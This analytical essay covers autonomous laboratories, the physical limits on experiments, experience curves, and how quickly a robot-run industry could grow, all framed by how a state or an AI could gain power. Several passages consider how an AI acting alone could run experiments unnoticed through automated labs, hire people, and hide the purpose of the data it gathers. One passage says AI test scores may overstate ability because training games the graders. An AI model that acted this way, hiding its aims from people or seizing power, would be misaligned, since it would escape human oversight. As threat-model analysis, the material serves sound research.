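### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory connects robots and instruments to software that chooses the next experiment. One of the best known is the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory use to search for new materials. Its loop, as Sisson (2026) describes it in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, goes roughly like this:

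1. An AI agent proposes an experiment, such as a mixture of powders to bake.
2. Robots mix the powders and load them into small crucibles.
3. Ovens bake the samples.
4. An X-ray machine scans the products, and for battery materials another instrument measures how well they conduct ions.
5. The agent interprets the measurements, for example by working out from the X-ray pattern which materials have formed.
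6. It uses the answer to propose the next experiment.

The choice of the next experiment does not require a language model. A common method fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each possible recipe x, the model gives a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), and the laboratory tries the recipe with the highest score:

score(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

The constant κ sets how much weight to give unfamiliar recipes. Suppose the model predicts that one oven temperature will give a product 70% pure, give or take 5 points, and another 60%, give or take 20. If κ is 1, the scores are 75 and 80, so the laboratory tries the second temperature. The product might be much purer than predicted, and even if it is less pure, the result will improve the model more than a test of the first temperature would.

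According to Sisson, the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Working day and night accounts for a factor of about four, since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40. Most of the rest presumably comes from handling many samples at once and losing no time between steps, because baking a powder takes as long for a robot as for a student. If experiments must be done one after another, each needs a day in the oven, and a student completes one a week, the robots can be at most seven times as fast.

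The A-Lab still needs people to keep it running and to set the direction of its research. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the robots often can't reset themselves. The system then alerts a graduate student, who logs in from home, even at night, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem.

Such a laboratory can also fail by quickly reporting results that take years to sort out, as the A-Lab did with its first famous result. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims. The team published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the correction revised the claims about both novelty and the outcomes of the syntheses.

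*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats choosing the next experiment and supporting a scientific claim as separate loops that fail in different ways. A laboratory can be very good at choosing experiments and still publish mistakes. These mistakes matter more if later experiments depend on them than if someone only wants a material that works, because a material that fails in use will soon reveal the error.

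### Other experiments in 2026

Some of the most striking results of 2026 came from better experimental recipes and needed no robots. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a version of Co-Scientist to grow semiconductors a single layer thick, which may be useful in future electronics. Researchers grow such films from hot vapour in a furnace, and the outcome depends on temperature, gas flow and many quirks of the apparatus. The AI adapted growth recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes. The researchers then grew three different semiconductors, each on the first attempt.

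Haozhe Wang of Duke University, whose team took part, said in Sun Tao's article *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (2026) that students had expected months more of reading and trial and error. Trial and error is needed because published recipes often work only with one laboratory's equipment and habits. The students' estimate is not a controlled comparison, and other laboratories had already grown all three materials. Still, the AI removed most of the rounds of trial and error, although each furnace run took as long as before. This kind of saving matters most when experiments must be done one after another.

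The same project had more difficulty with MXenes, layered materials that chemists usually make by a hazardous etching process. Researchers used Co-Scientist with a partly automated reactor to find a safer route. TechFeed reports that this took 25 rounds of human feedback and that people led the materials work throughout. The product has layers like the target's, but the researchers have not yet confirmed its atomic structure. Wang does not call the process a fully closed loop, because people remain essential to it.

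A laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden comes closer to a closed loop, and it works with living cells. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how researchers there added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally built to search for drugs. They gave the system existing knowledge of the genome and metabolism of brewer's yeast, along with earlier studies. The AI then picked questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and revised its model of the yeast. People chose the research priorities, judged the wider meaning of the results and oversaw the ethics.

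Yeast suits such a laboratory well because it is cheap and safe, grows in small wells that robots can handle by the hundred, and can divide about every ninety minutes. A growth test takes a day or two, so even a perfect AI with perfect robots could run only about 200 to 400 tests a year if each had to finish before the next began. The same number of consecutive tests in mice could take decades.

In physics, each round of proposing, running and learning from an experiment can take only minutes. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), an AI agent set up an instrument for nuclear magnetic resonance, which studies atomic nuclei through their response to radio waves. It ran 151 experiments in 20.8 hours, or about one every eight minutes. A person set the goal and could suggest ideas during the work. The agent proposed each change, tried it, and recorded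 what it had learned. It had to judge every result by a measure fixed at the start, so it could not make its results look better by changing the test.

*Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (2026) describes another agent, which measured the electrical behaviour of thin semiconductors and chose the electric and magnetic fields for each scan. The agent was tried out on existing data before it ran the real instrument, and a human expert decided during these trials whether its instructions needed improving. In both projects the instrument responds to electronic commands, which makes automation much easier than it is for work done by hand, such as dissecting a mouse. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

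These systems would be useful to an AI acting on its own, since a laboratory controlled by software can run experiments without anyone there knowing who requested them. But the AI would still depend on people to refill powders and clear jams. For a state, the main problem would be building enough laboratories.

### How short can an experiment be?

More robots can run more experiments at once, and better instruments can sometimes produce a result sooner. How much either helps depends on the slowest physical process in the experiment.

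| Experiment | What sets the minimum time | Typical time | Can more equipment shorten it? | Can better measurement shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical synthesis | Reaction rates, heating, cooling and purification | Minutes to days per step | It lets chemists try many recipes at once, but the steps of one recipe must still follow each other | Yes, by showing when a reaction has finished |
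| Cell culture | Cell division: about 20 minutes for fast bacteria, a day for many human cells | Days to weeks | It allows more tests at once, but the cells grow no faster | Somewhat, by detecting a change in fewer cells |
| Animal study | Growth, breeding and the course of the disease | Weeks to about two years in mice | Very little | Yes, if an early sign such as a blood test predicts the outcome |
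| Clinical trial | How soon patients recover, fall ill or develop side effects | Months to years | More clinics and patients shorten the wait for rare events, but not for slow ones | Yes, if an early sign predicts the outcome |
| Materials ageing | Corrosion, fatigue and slow chemical change | Weeks under harsh conditions, years under normal ones | Ovens can speed up ageing if heat causes the same damage as time | Often a lot, if the damage builds up steadily |

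Better measurement helps most when something changes at a steady rate. Suppose a battery loses 2% of its capacity each year. An instrument that can detect a 1% loss takes six months to detect the decline, while one that can detect a 0.1% loss takes about 18 days. The shorter test can mislead, because some batteries fade slowly for hundreds of charges and then fail quickly. If cells double once a day, a detector a thousand times more sensitive saves only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply their number by about a thousand.

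Heating a material to age it faster can save even more time. For many kinds of chemical damage, the speed-up follows a formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius:

speed-up = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy barrier that the damaging reaction has to overcome. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a material ages about 96 times as fast at 85°C as at 25°C, so 38 days in an 85°C oven age it about as much as ten years at 25°C.

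But if E is really 0.5 electronvolts, those 38 days represent only 2.7 years. An engineer can estimate E by ageing samples at several temperatures, which takes more time. An AI research system could plan these tests well, but for a truly new material it would still have to wait for some of the results.

### Which delays could people remove?

Many of the delays in today's laboratories come from habit or cost. Samples sit overnight because the staff have gone home, and experiments wait for months because too many scientists want the same instrument. DeBardeleben also cites the work around each measurement, such as preparing the specimen and passing a safety review. A government in a hurry could remove many of these delays by paying for night shifts and duplicate equipment, much as governments did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

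So far, spending on automated laboratories is small compared with the supply of ideas to test. Google DeepMind mentions a $100 million American programme for a national network of such laboratories. According to ForkLog, the company announced plans in December 2025 for a British laboratory that would make hundreds of candidate materials a day. At 300 a day, it would need more than three years to make all 380,000 materials that the company's GNoME system had predicted to be stable. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that without major changes, automated ideas will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

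How much a laboratory gains from removing these delays depends on how long the remaining steps take. Suppose a project needs ten three-week experiments, run one after another, and cells have to grow for four days in each. If money and robots remove everything except the growing time, the project shrinks from 210 days to 40, which is about five times faster. If the cells need sixteen days in each experiment, the project still takes 160 days, which is only 1.3 times faster.

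Researchers can often replace a slow experiment with a faster one. Google DeepMind writes that "even automation cannot rush nature's clock", and that is true of any particular experiment. But a biologist who needs a protein can make it in bacteria instead of human cells, or in a cell-free mixture that takes hours, and a chemist can look for a catalyst that speeds up a reaction. Somebody has to check that the faster substitute gives the same answer, but a laboratory may need to do this only once and can then use the substitute hundreds of times.

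Such substitutes are least useful when researchers are studying the slow process itself. To find out whether an implant lasts twenty years in the body, or whether a drug harms children whose mothers took it, researchers can look for early signs, but they can't be sure the signs are reliable until enough time has passed in at least some cases. Developers who don't need to know the long-term answer can skip that wait. An attacker, for example, may need a machine to work only once, and wouldn't have to show that it will survive decades of flights, as a company selling an aircraft does.

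## What can only be learned by doing?

Some things can only be learned through practice, though a better learner may need far less of it. People who say that AI will have to "learn by doing" may mean that factories cut their costs as they produce more, that laboratory skill is hard to put into words, or that AI systems need practice in the real world before they can achieve much there.

### The experience curve

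In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, showed that the labour needed to build an airframe fell as a factory built more of the same type. The pattern is now known as Wright's law, or the experience curve:

cost = a·x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units built so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. Every doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate. Wright's value for b was one third, according to *Learning by Doing* (2011), which gives a learning rate of about 21%. Our World in Data uses the example of solar panels, which have a learning rate of about 20%.

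At 20%, b is 0.32. If the first machine costs $1 million, the second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000. The cost falls by slightly more than half over the first ten machines. Another fall of the same percentage takes ninety more machines, and the one after that takes nine hundred more.

How much this matters to a would-be leader depends on how many machines it needs. A government can usually afford a handful of very expensive weapons. But 100,000 drones would cost $100 billion if the unit cost stayed at $1 million, and about $3.6 billion if it started there and fell at a 20% learning rate.

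In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow based a theory of growth on learning from experience. Other economists projected technological progress as a trend over time, which Arrow called "basically a confession of ignorance", according to *Arrow’s ‘Learning by Doing’ and Complexity Economics*. He concluded from the psychology of learning that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. If so, high output helps mainly because it keeps producing new problems, and an AI that could foresee those problems would need less output to learn the same amount.

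### What made the Liberty ships cheaper?

The Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel that American yards built by the thousand during the Second World War, is the textbook case of learning by doing. The first took 244 days to build, and within about two years the average had fallen to around 40 days. A 1965 study attributed the fall in labour per ship to what workers and managers had learned.

But the yards had also installed a lot of new equipment. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that accounting for this equipment changed the estimated rate of learning, and that some of the gain came from lower quality. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright offered three possible explanations for it.

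Experience is hard to separate from other causes of falling costs. Lower prices increase sales, so falling costs can cause higher production as well as result from it. Production also tends to grow exponentially, so the logarithm of experience rises almost linearly with time. A statistician then can't tell whether costs fell because factories had made more or because time had passed.

World War II helps separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, because armies ordered what the battlefield required, and output rose steeply and then fell. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity and cost data on more than 500 military products. They found that experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. At Ford, for example, the labour needed for each M-20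 armoured car kept falling even after monthly production had dropped. The effect of experience varied widely between products, though, and was weak for some.

Even the half due to experience may not all come from production. In this study, "experience" stands for anything that grows with a product's output, including research on how to make it. Lafond and colleagues cite earlier work on the chemical industry, where costs followed production most closely for products with their own research projects. They also cite evidence that many technologies improve substantially before anyone sells them. An AI research system could presumably do much of that research without waiting for a factory to make more units.

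### Learning more from each unit

Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much as people do from each unit built. That would be like having ten times as much experience:

cost = a·(10x)^(−b) = 10^(−b)·a·x^(−b)

With a 20% learning rate, 10^(−b) is about 0.48. Costs would fall by slightly more than half when the superintelligence took over, and after that each doubling would still cut them by 20%.

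| Units built | Latest unit, human engineers | Latest unit, ten times as much learned from each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $477,000 | $227,000 |
| 100 | $227,000 | $108,000 |
| 1,000 | $108,000 | $52,000 |
| 10,000 | $52,000 | $25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |

This one-time shift looks modest in dollars but saves a lot of time. To cut the cost per unit to a tenth of the first unit's, human engineers would have to build about 1,280 units and the superintelligence about 128. At ten units a week, the superintelligence would need three months, while the engineers would need two and a half years.

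A superintelligence might also make the curve steeper, so that each doubling of cumulative production cut costs by, say, 30% instead of 20%. Davidson doubts this, because the AI's advantage over people would then have to keep growing. An AI that began by learning ten times as much as people from each unit produced would end up learning thousands of times as much, and it isn't obvious why that would happen.

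Such large ratios do occur. Modern engineers can design a rope bridge that holds the first time because they know the physics and can measure the rope. Builders without that knowledge might have needed hundreds of failed attempts. Davidson accepts that a superintelligence might find similar shortcuts, and that it might keep improving a design after human engineers had run out of ideas. He allows for a one-time gain of perhaps 10,000-fold, which at a 20% learning rate would cut costs by about 95%. Nobody has data on this, but the size of the gain would make a large difference to how quickly robots could build more robots.

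### Skill that nobody wrote down

Experience curves describe products that somebody already knows how to make. Getting an experiment or a device to work at all can depend on tacit knowledge, which people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, but pass on by working together.

The sociologist Harry Collins (2000) gives an example in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million, while no laboratory elsewhere managed more than about 50 million. Physicists at Glasgow succeeded only in June 1999, after a week's visit to Moscow and two week-long visits from a Russian colleague.

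Much of what they learned sounds simple. The Russian hung the crystal from a much shorter thread. He used a poorer vacuum for the trial runs, which halved the pumping time. Above all, he patiently kept making tiny adjustments for days after the Glasgow group would have accepted the result. A published diagram showed the short thread, but readers could easily have taken the diagram for a simplified sketch.

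Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that such visits pass on. An AI might be able to obtain each of them in some other way:

| What the newcomer lacks | How an AI might get it |
|---|---|
| Details that the expert keeps secret or has no room to publish | Longer laboratory records, if the expert will share them |
| Details that the expert doesn't think to mention and the newcomer doesn't think to ask about | Asking far more questions, or trying many variations |
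| Things that people can show but not describe | Video |
| Habits whose importance nobody has noticed | Comparing recordings of successful and failed attempts |
| Abilities that people have without knowing how, such as speaking grammatically | Learning from examples |

Language models learned to write fluent, grammatical text without anyone giving them a full set of grammar rules.

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o records of online mathematics lessons that showed how expert tutors would respond to children's mistakes, and asked it to work out the steps the experts were following. Novice tutors who read the model's advice came closer to the experts' standard than novices who read advice drawn from interviews with experts. The model had recovered some of the knowledge that the experts used but could not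 put into words. A laboratory notebook would give a model less to work from, because it leaves out most of what a chemist does by hand, whereas a text conversation records nearly everything an online tutor does.

Better reasoning might also replace some tacit knowledge. Collins told Physics Today about scientists who tried to build a new kind of laser from published articles and always failed. They put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which seemed natural from the circuit diagram, but this made one of the electrical leads too long for the laser to work. A physicist who suspected that the lead's length mattered could have calculated its effect. An AI that checked every part of the design this way might have built the laser without visiting anyone.

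The twenty-year delay in the sapphire case is therefore a poor estimate of how long tacit knowledge would delay an AI. Some of that delay came from politics and from doubts about whether the Russian result was genuine. A machine that could make its own small adjustments day and night would also skip the time people need to learn patience with the work. It would still need a physical apparatus, and each good measurement took about twenty minutes once the chamber was ready.

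### A trial with 153 beginners

The best direct test of whether AI can pass on laboratory skill is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to complete a series of biology tasks. Nobody taught them how to do the work. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

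AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. On average, the AI group got further through the steps of each task, and its members who managed to grow cells did so sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

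*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, found that AI raised novices' accuracy on written and computer-based biology questions from about 5% to more than 17%. We would expect this gap between the two results if much laboratory skill is tacit. Both groups in the laboratory trial also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a flask. However, some of the difficulty came from bad information rather than a lack of manual skill, because the AI models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use and beginners couldn't tell.

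The trial can't rule out a fairly large benefit. So few people finished that it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025, and a member of the team wrote for METR (2026) that four new leading models came out while it was running. Two in five participants who had AI never showed it a picture of their work. A 2026 model that watched through a camera and corrected mistakes as they happened might do much better, but nobody has published a trial of one on this scale.

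Beginners are also the wrong people to study if the leader is a state, because a state can order trained technicians to do the work. The result matters more if the leader is an AI acting on its own, which might have to direct whoever it could hire.

### Does AI itself need practice?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, applies the idea of learning by doing to AI systems themselves. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. He argues that this would not quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything:

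1. Skill needs practice. AI systems become good at the tasks they train on, which is why a model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law.
2. AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet contains plenty of advice on how to negotiate or run a company, but few step-by-step records of people doing it. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other tasks, Reed thinks, today's training is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.
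3. More efficient learning cannot help where there are no data to learn from.
4. Simulation cannot supply the missing data. A system that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether it is simulating the task correctly. Where success depends on how customers or opponents react, the information doesn't exist until they do.
5. AI must therefore work throughout the real economy before it can become superhuman at most things.

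The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in isolation to keep getting better at tests but not much better at anything else. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known programming test. Companies also pay for training data that look nearly identical to popular tests, according to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, so test scores may already overstate what their models can do.

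The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. AI has learned what it can from the internet, he argues, and must now learn by doing, so "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". His example is the self-driving car, which took decades because developers could not let it learn by crashing millions of times, as a chess program can learn by losing millions of games. The example is less persuasive for weapons, because an army at war could crash a thousand cheap drones to improve the next one, whereas a self-driving car has to be safer than human drivers on public roads.

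### Ways around the shortage

The main reply to Reed is that AI could learn far more from each example. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, a tiny fraction of what the self-driving company Waymo needed. The comparison overstates how efficiently the teenager learns, because it leaves out sixteen years of learning to see and move, but it does show that someone can learn to drive without millions of hours on the road.

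Reed answers that no gain in efficiency helps when there is no data. That is true, but somebody can usually produce a few examples. Suppose a skill takes a million real attempts to learn today. A system that learned a thousand times as efficiently would need a thousand attempts, which one company could arrange in its own facilities. Reed's first two premises could then be right and his conclusion still wrong, because AI would need some practice in the real world but wouldn't have to spread throughout the economy to get it.

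AI could also learn on the job, as people do when they start work in an unfamiliar field. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could perfect a method for this without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But they would have programs, games, mathematics and scientific data, and could hold some subjects back to test whether a method worked on new material. Davidson expects a method that passed such tests to need only a small sample of real tasks as a final check. Sceptics doubt that a method developed entirely on digital problems would work in the physical world, and nobody has yet shown that it would.

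Companies can buy some of the missing data, and they already spend billions of dollars a year on it. They pay experts to design practice tasks and could pay workers to wear cameras. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to train on them would probably fail. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice tasks for AI developers, said that there are too few experts to hire and that rushing the work produces "slop". These are good reasons to expect delay, but even Reed does not think such problems would stop the process. He estimates that they would lengthen it by several years.

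Robotics provides some evidence that simulation can replace practice. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that a drone called Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its control program had learned almost entirely in simulation. The researchers used data from a few real flights to correct the simulator, which made the simulated practice useful.

Racing suits this method unusually well because the physics is well understood and the drone always flies the same course. Swift had not learned to recover from a crash, and it relied on its surroundings looking the same as in training. Reed's own example is deciding which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. The answer depends on how the Russians respond, and a simulator built in advance can't include responses they haven't thought of yet.

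AI's forecasting results in 2026 are harder to reconcile with Reed's view, because they concern events outside the data centre. In September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). The professionals had led by about 20 points per question in spring 2025, and AI closed that gap without first running governments or companies.

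Forecasters get practice data without having to produce it, because the answer to every question eventually becomes known. They also don't need to act. A forecast on Metaculus usually doesn't affect an election, but an enemy changes its plans when it sees a new weapon. Reed had this problem in the board game Twilight Imperium, where he would plan his strategy for weeks and the other players would make it useless within minutes.

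The shortage of practice would be much less serious for a state than for an AI acting alone. A state can order its army, laboratories and weapons factories to record their work and test the AI's ideas, while an AI hidden in a data centre would have to obtain such records without revealing what they were for. Neither would be very short of practice in hacking, because an attacker can practise on copies of real software.

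## How fast could an automated industry grow?

An industry run entirely by robots could probably double its output about once a year at first. That growth could change the balance of power over five years, but it would add only about 40% to output in six months. A leader needs industry because a successful experiment produces only a design, and the weapons still have to be built. Roughly nine tenths of the money spent on the Manhattan Project went on building plants and producing uranium and plutonium, rather than on designing and making the bombs. Industry also has to build the large machines that some experiments need.

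Today a country gains little from building more factories than its people can run. If AI can do the work, labour becomes one more thing that industry produces. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that workers, machines and ideas could then all grow along with output, so standard economic models predict accelerating growth. It adds that bottlenecks other than labour may also be holding growth at its present rate. Rapid, compounding growth in which machines build and run more machines is called an industrial explosion.

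### From human hands to nanotechnology

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages.

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated speed | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | A single gain of about tenfold | Gaps between average and top workers and firms |
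| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Output doubles about once a year at first | What factories and robots cost, compared with what they produce |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that can build almost anything | Output doubles in days or weeks | How fast fruit flies and rats multiply |

Davidson and Hadshar expect rapid growth in automated industry to start later than the intelligence explosion, because data on physical work is scarce. They also expect it to be slower, because robots improve more slowly than AI software does, and making millions of them would take years.

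In the first stage, workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI tells them how to do their jobs better. The tenfold gain comes from multiplying three guesses: better instructions make individual workers about twice as productive, better management makes firms about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over desk jobs. The product is twelve, which the paper rounds to ten.

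The tenfold estimate looks too high. The best firms do well partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. The third factor, a doubling of manual workers, might hold in a rich country, but worldwide they already outnumber desk workers, so their number can't double. Ten times the output would also need far more steel, machinery and electricity than the world now produces. According to a summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, the tenfold gain would come within a few years, but in the most detailed model of an automated economy, described below, just doubling the energy supply takes about four years. Even a twofold gain would still be useful to a leader, because this stage needs no robots.

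For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the paper has "billions" by mistake). At that rate, they would take about two years to add as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. Better management by AI might make them two to four times faster.

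The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, under expert control, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over many years. If the number of robots doubled every year, their makers would have to pay for new factories almost at once. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one to two years, then lower it to about one year because AI would do the engineering and management cheaply.

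These estimates are very rough. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years".

Growth should then speed up, because robots get cheaper as factories make more of them, and halving the cost of a robot doubles the growth rate. From experience curves in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. The range sounds narrow, but it makes a big difference. If the first doubling takes a year and the cost falls smoothly, the results are:

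| Doublings of the robot population needed to double the growth rate | Time until the population doubles every week | Growth in the population by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 years | About 50-fold |
| 3 | Just under 5 years | About 140,000-fold |
| 5 | About 7.6 years | About 380 million-fold |

None of these times allows for how long a factory takes to build, which becomes a serious limit as growth speeds up.

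### An economy of robots and steel

Both of Forethought's methods measure output in dollars, as if a dollar's worth of cars were as useful for building a factory as a dollar's worth of machine tools. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, avoids this problem by tracking what each industry needs from every other industry. He assumes that AI can do all the work that people do, including controlling robots, but that nobody invents anything else.

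The mathematics comes from John von Neumann, who worked out how to find the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. A made-up economy with only two products, robots and steel, shows how this works. A robot in the steelworks makes 6 tonnes of steel a year. A robot in the workshop uses 6 tonnes a year to build three new robots. Steel made in one year is available the next, and nothing wears out.

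| Start of year | Robots | Tonnes of steel | Robots sent to the steelworks | Robots sent to the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 600 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,200 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 800 | 400 |

Everything doubles each year. In the notation that QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* uses, A lists what each activity needs and B what it produces. If x is how much of each activity the economy does, the maximum growth factor is the largest α for which some x satisfies

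xB ≥ αxA

In words, the economy must end the year with at least α times as much of every product as it started with. In the first year of the example, xA is 300 robots and 600 tonnes, and xB is 600 robots and 1,200 tonnes, so α is 2.

No other division of the robots would allow faster steady growth. If everything grows by a factor of α, each workshop robot will need 6α tonnes for next year's work, so there must be α steelworks robots for every workshop robot. Those α + 1 robots have to increase by a factor of α, and the three new robots are the whole increase:

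(α − 1)(α + 1) = 3

This gives α² = 4, so α is 2.

Now suppose that the economy starts with 300 robots but only 60 tonnes of steel. That is enough steel for only ten robots to build new ones in the first year, so the other 290 make steel and the total rises to 330. By the end of the second year it can reach 840, compared with 1,200 in the balanced economy, and from then on it doubles every year. Starting with the wrong mix causes a delay but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

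A need for human workers would limit growth. If every robot needed a human operator and the number of operators grew by 1% a year, the economy could grow by only 1% a year once all the operators had jobs, however much steel it had.

### The same sum for 402 industries

Binder does this calculation for the American economy. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from the others. Binder takes the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and adds the buildings and equipment each industry uses. He then replaces the workers with robots and computer chips and finds that, at the maximum growth rate, output would double about once a year.

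The real economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up about 17% of output, compared with 1% in the real economy, and construction would make up nearly 20%, compared with 5%.

Binder's longer series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses 398 of the industries and adds obstacles one at a time. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates.

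| Obstacle added | Factories run as much as they do today | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None, and labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New buildings wait six months on average before use, and equipment one month | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

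The price of robots has surprisingly little effect on the growth rate. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, an economy running day and night would double in 1.5 years instead of 0.9, before accounting for the other obstacles. Consumption matters more, and nobody knows how much of its output such a society would choose to consume, though a government preparing for war might reinvest almost everything.

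These growth rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy is more like the one with too little steel. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to reach the right mix without lowering anyone's standard of living. Machinery and metals could double within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations take a lot of capital. They could not double within two years even if the economy reinvested everything it could.

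With a half-year construction delay and half of income saved, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Taking apart houses and shops for their materials would shorten this by a few months at most.

In this model, a planner who knows every industry's needs always makes the best investment. Real investors would make mistakes, and Binder acknowledges that they might also be slow to start. But new technology, which the model leaves out, would make growth faster. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, since the analyses depend on the assumption that AI can do all the work, and Binder writes that current AI systems are not close to that.

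A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, a version of the first part, suggested that semiconductor factories might be the main bottleneck because they are extremely complicated and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the total capital, but admitted that he had not looked into them in detail and that grouping them into a larger category might obscure the problem. This leaves a gap in the argument, because small industries can hold up large ones, as carmakers found in 2021 when they ran out of cheap chips.

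### How many robots can the world make now?

The world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) counted the robots that factories make today and asked what would happen if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Current doubling time of production | Plausible yearly production by the end of 2030 |
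|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | Not estimated |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million, perhaps 300–500 million |

The doubling time for humanoid robots is a poor guide to the future. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Wars give a better idea of how quickly factories can respond to real demand. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with government funding.

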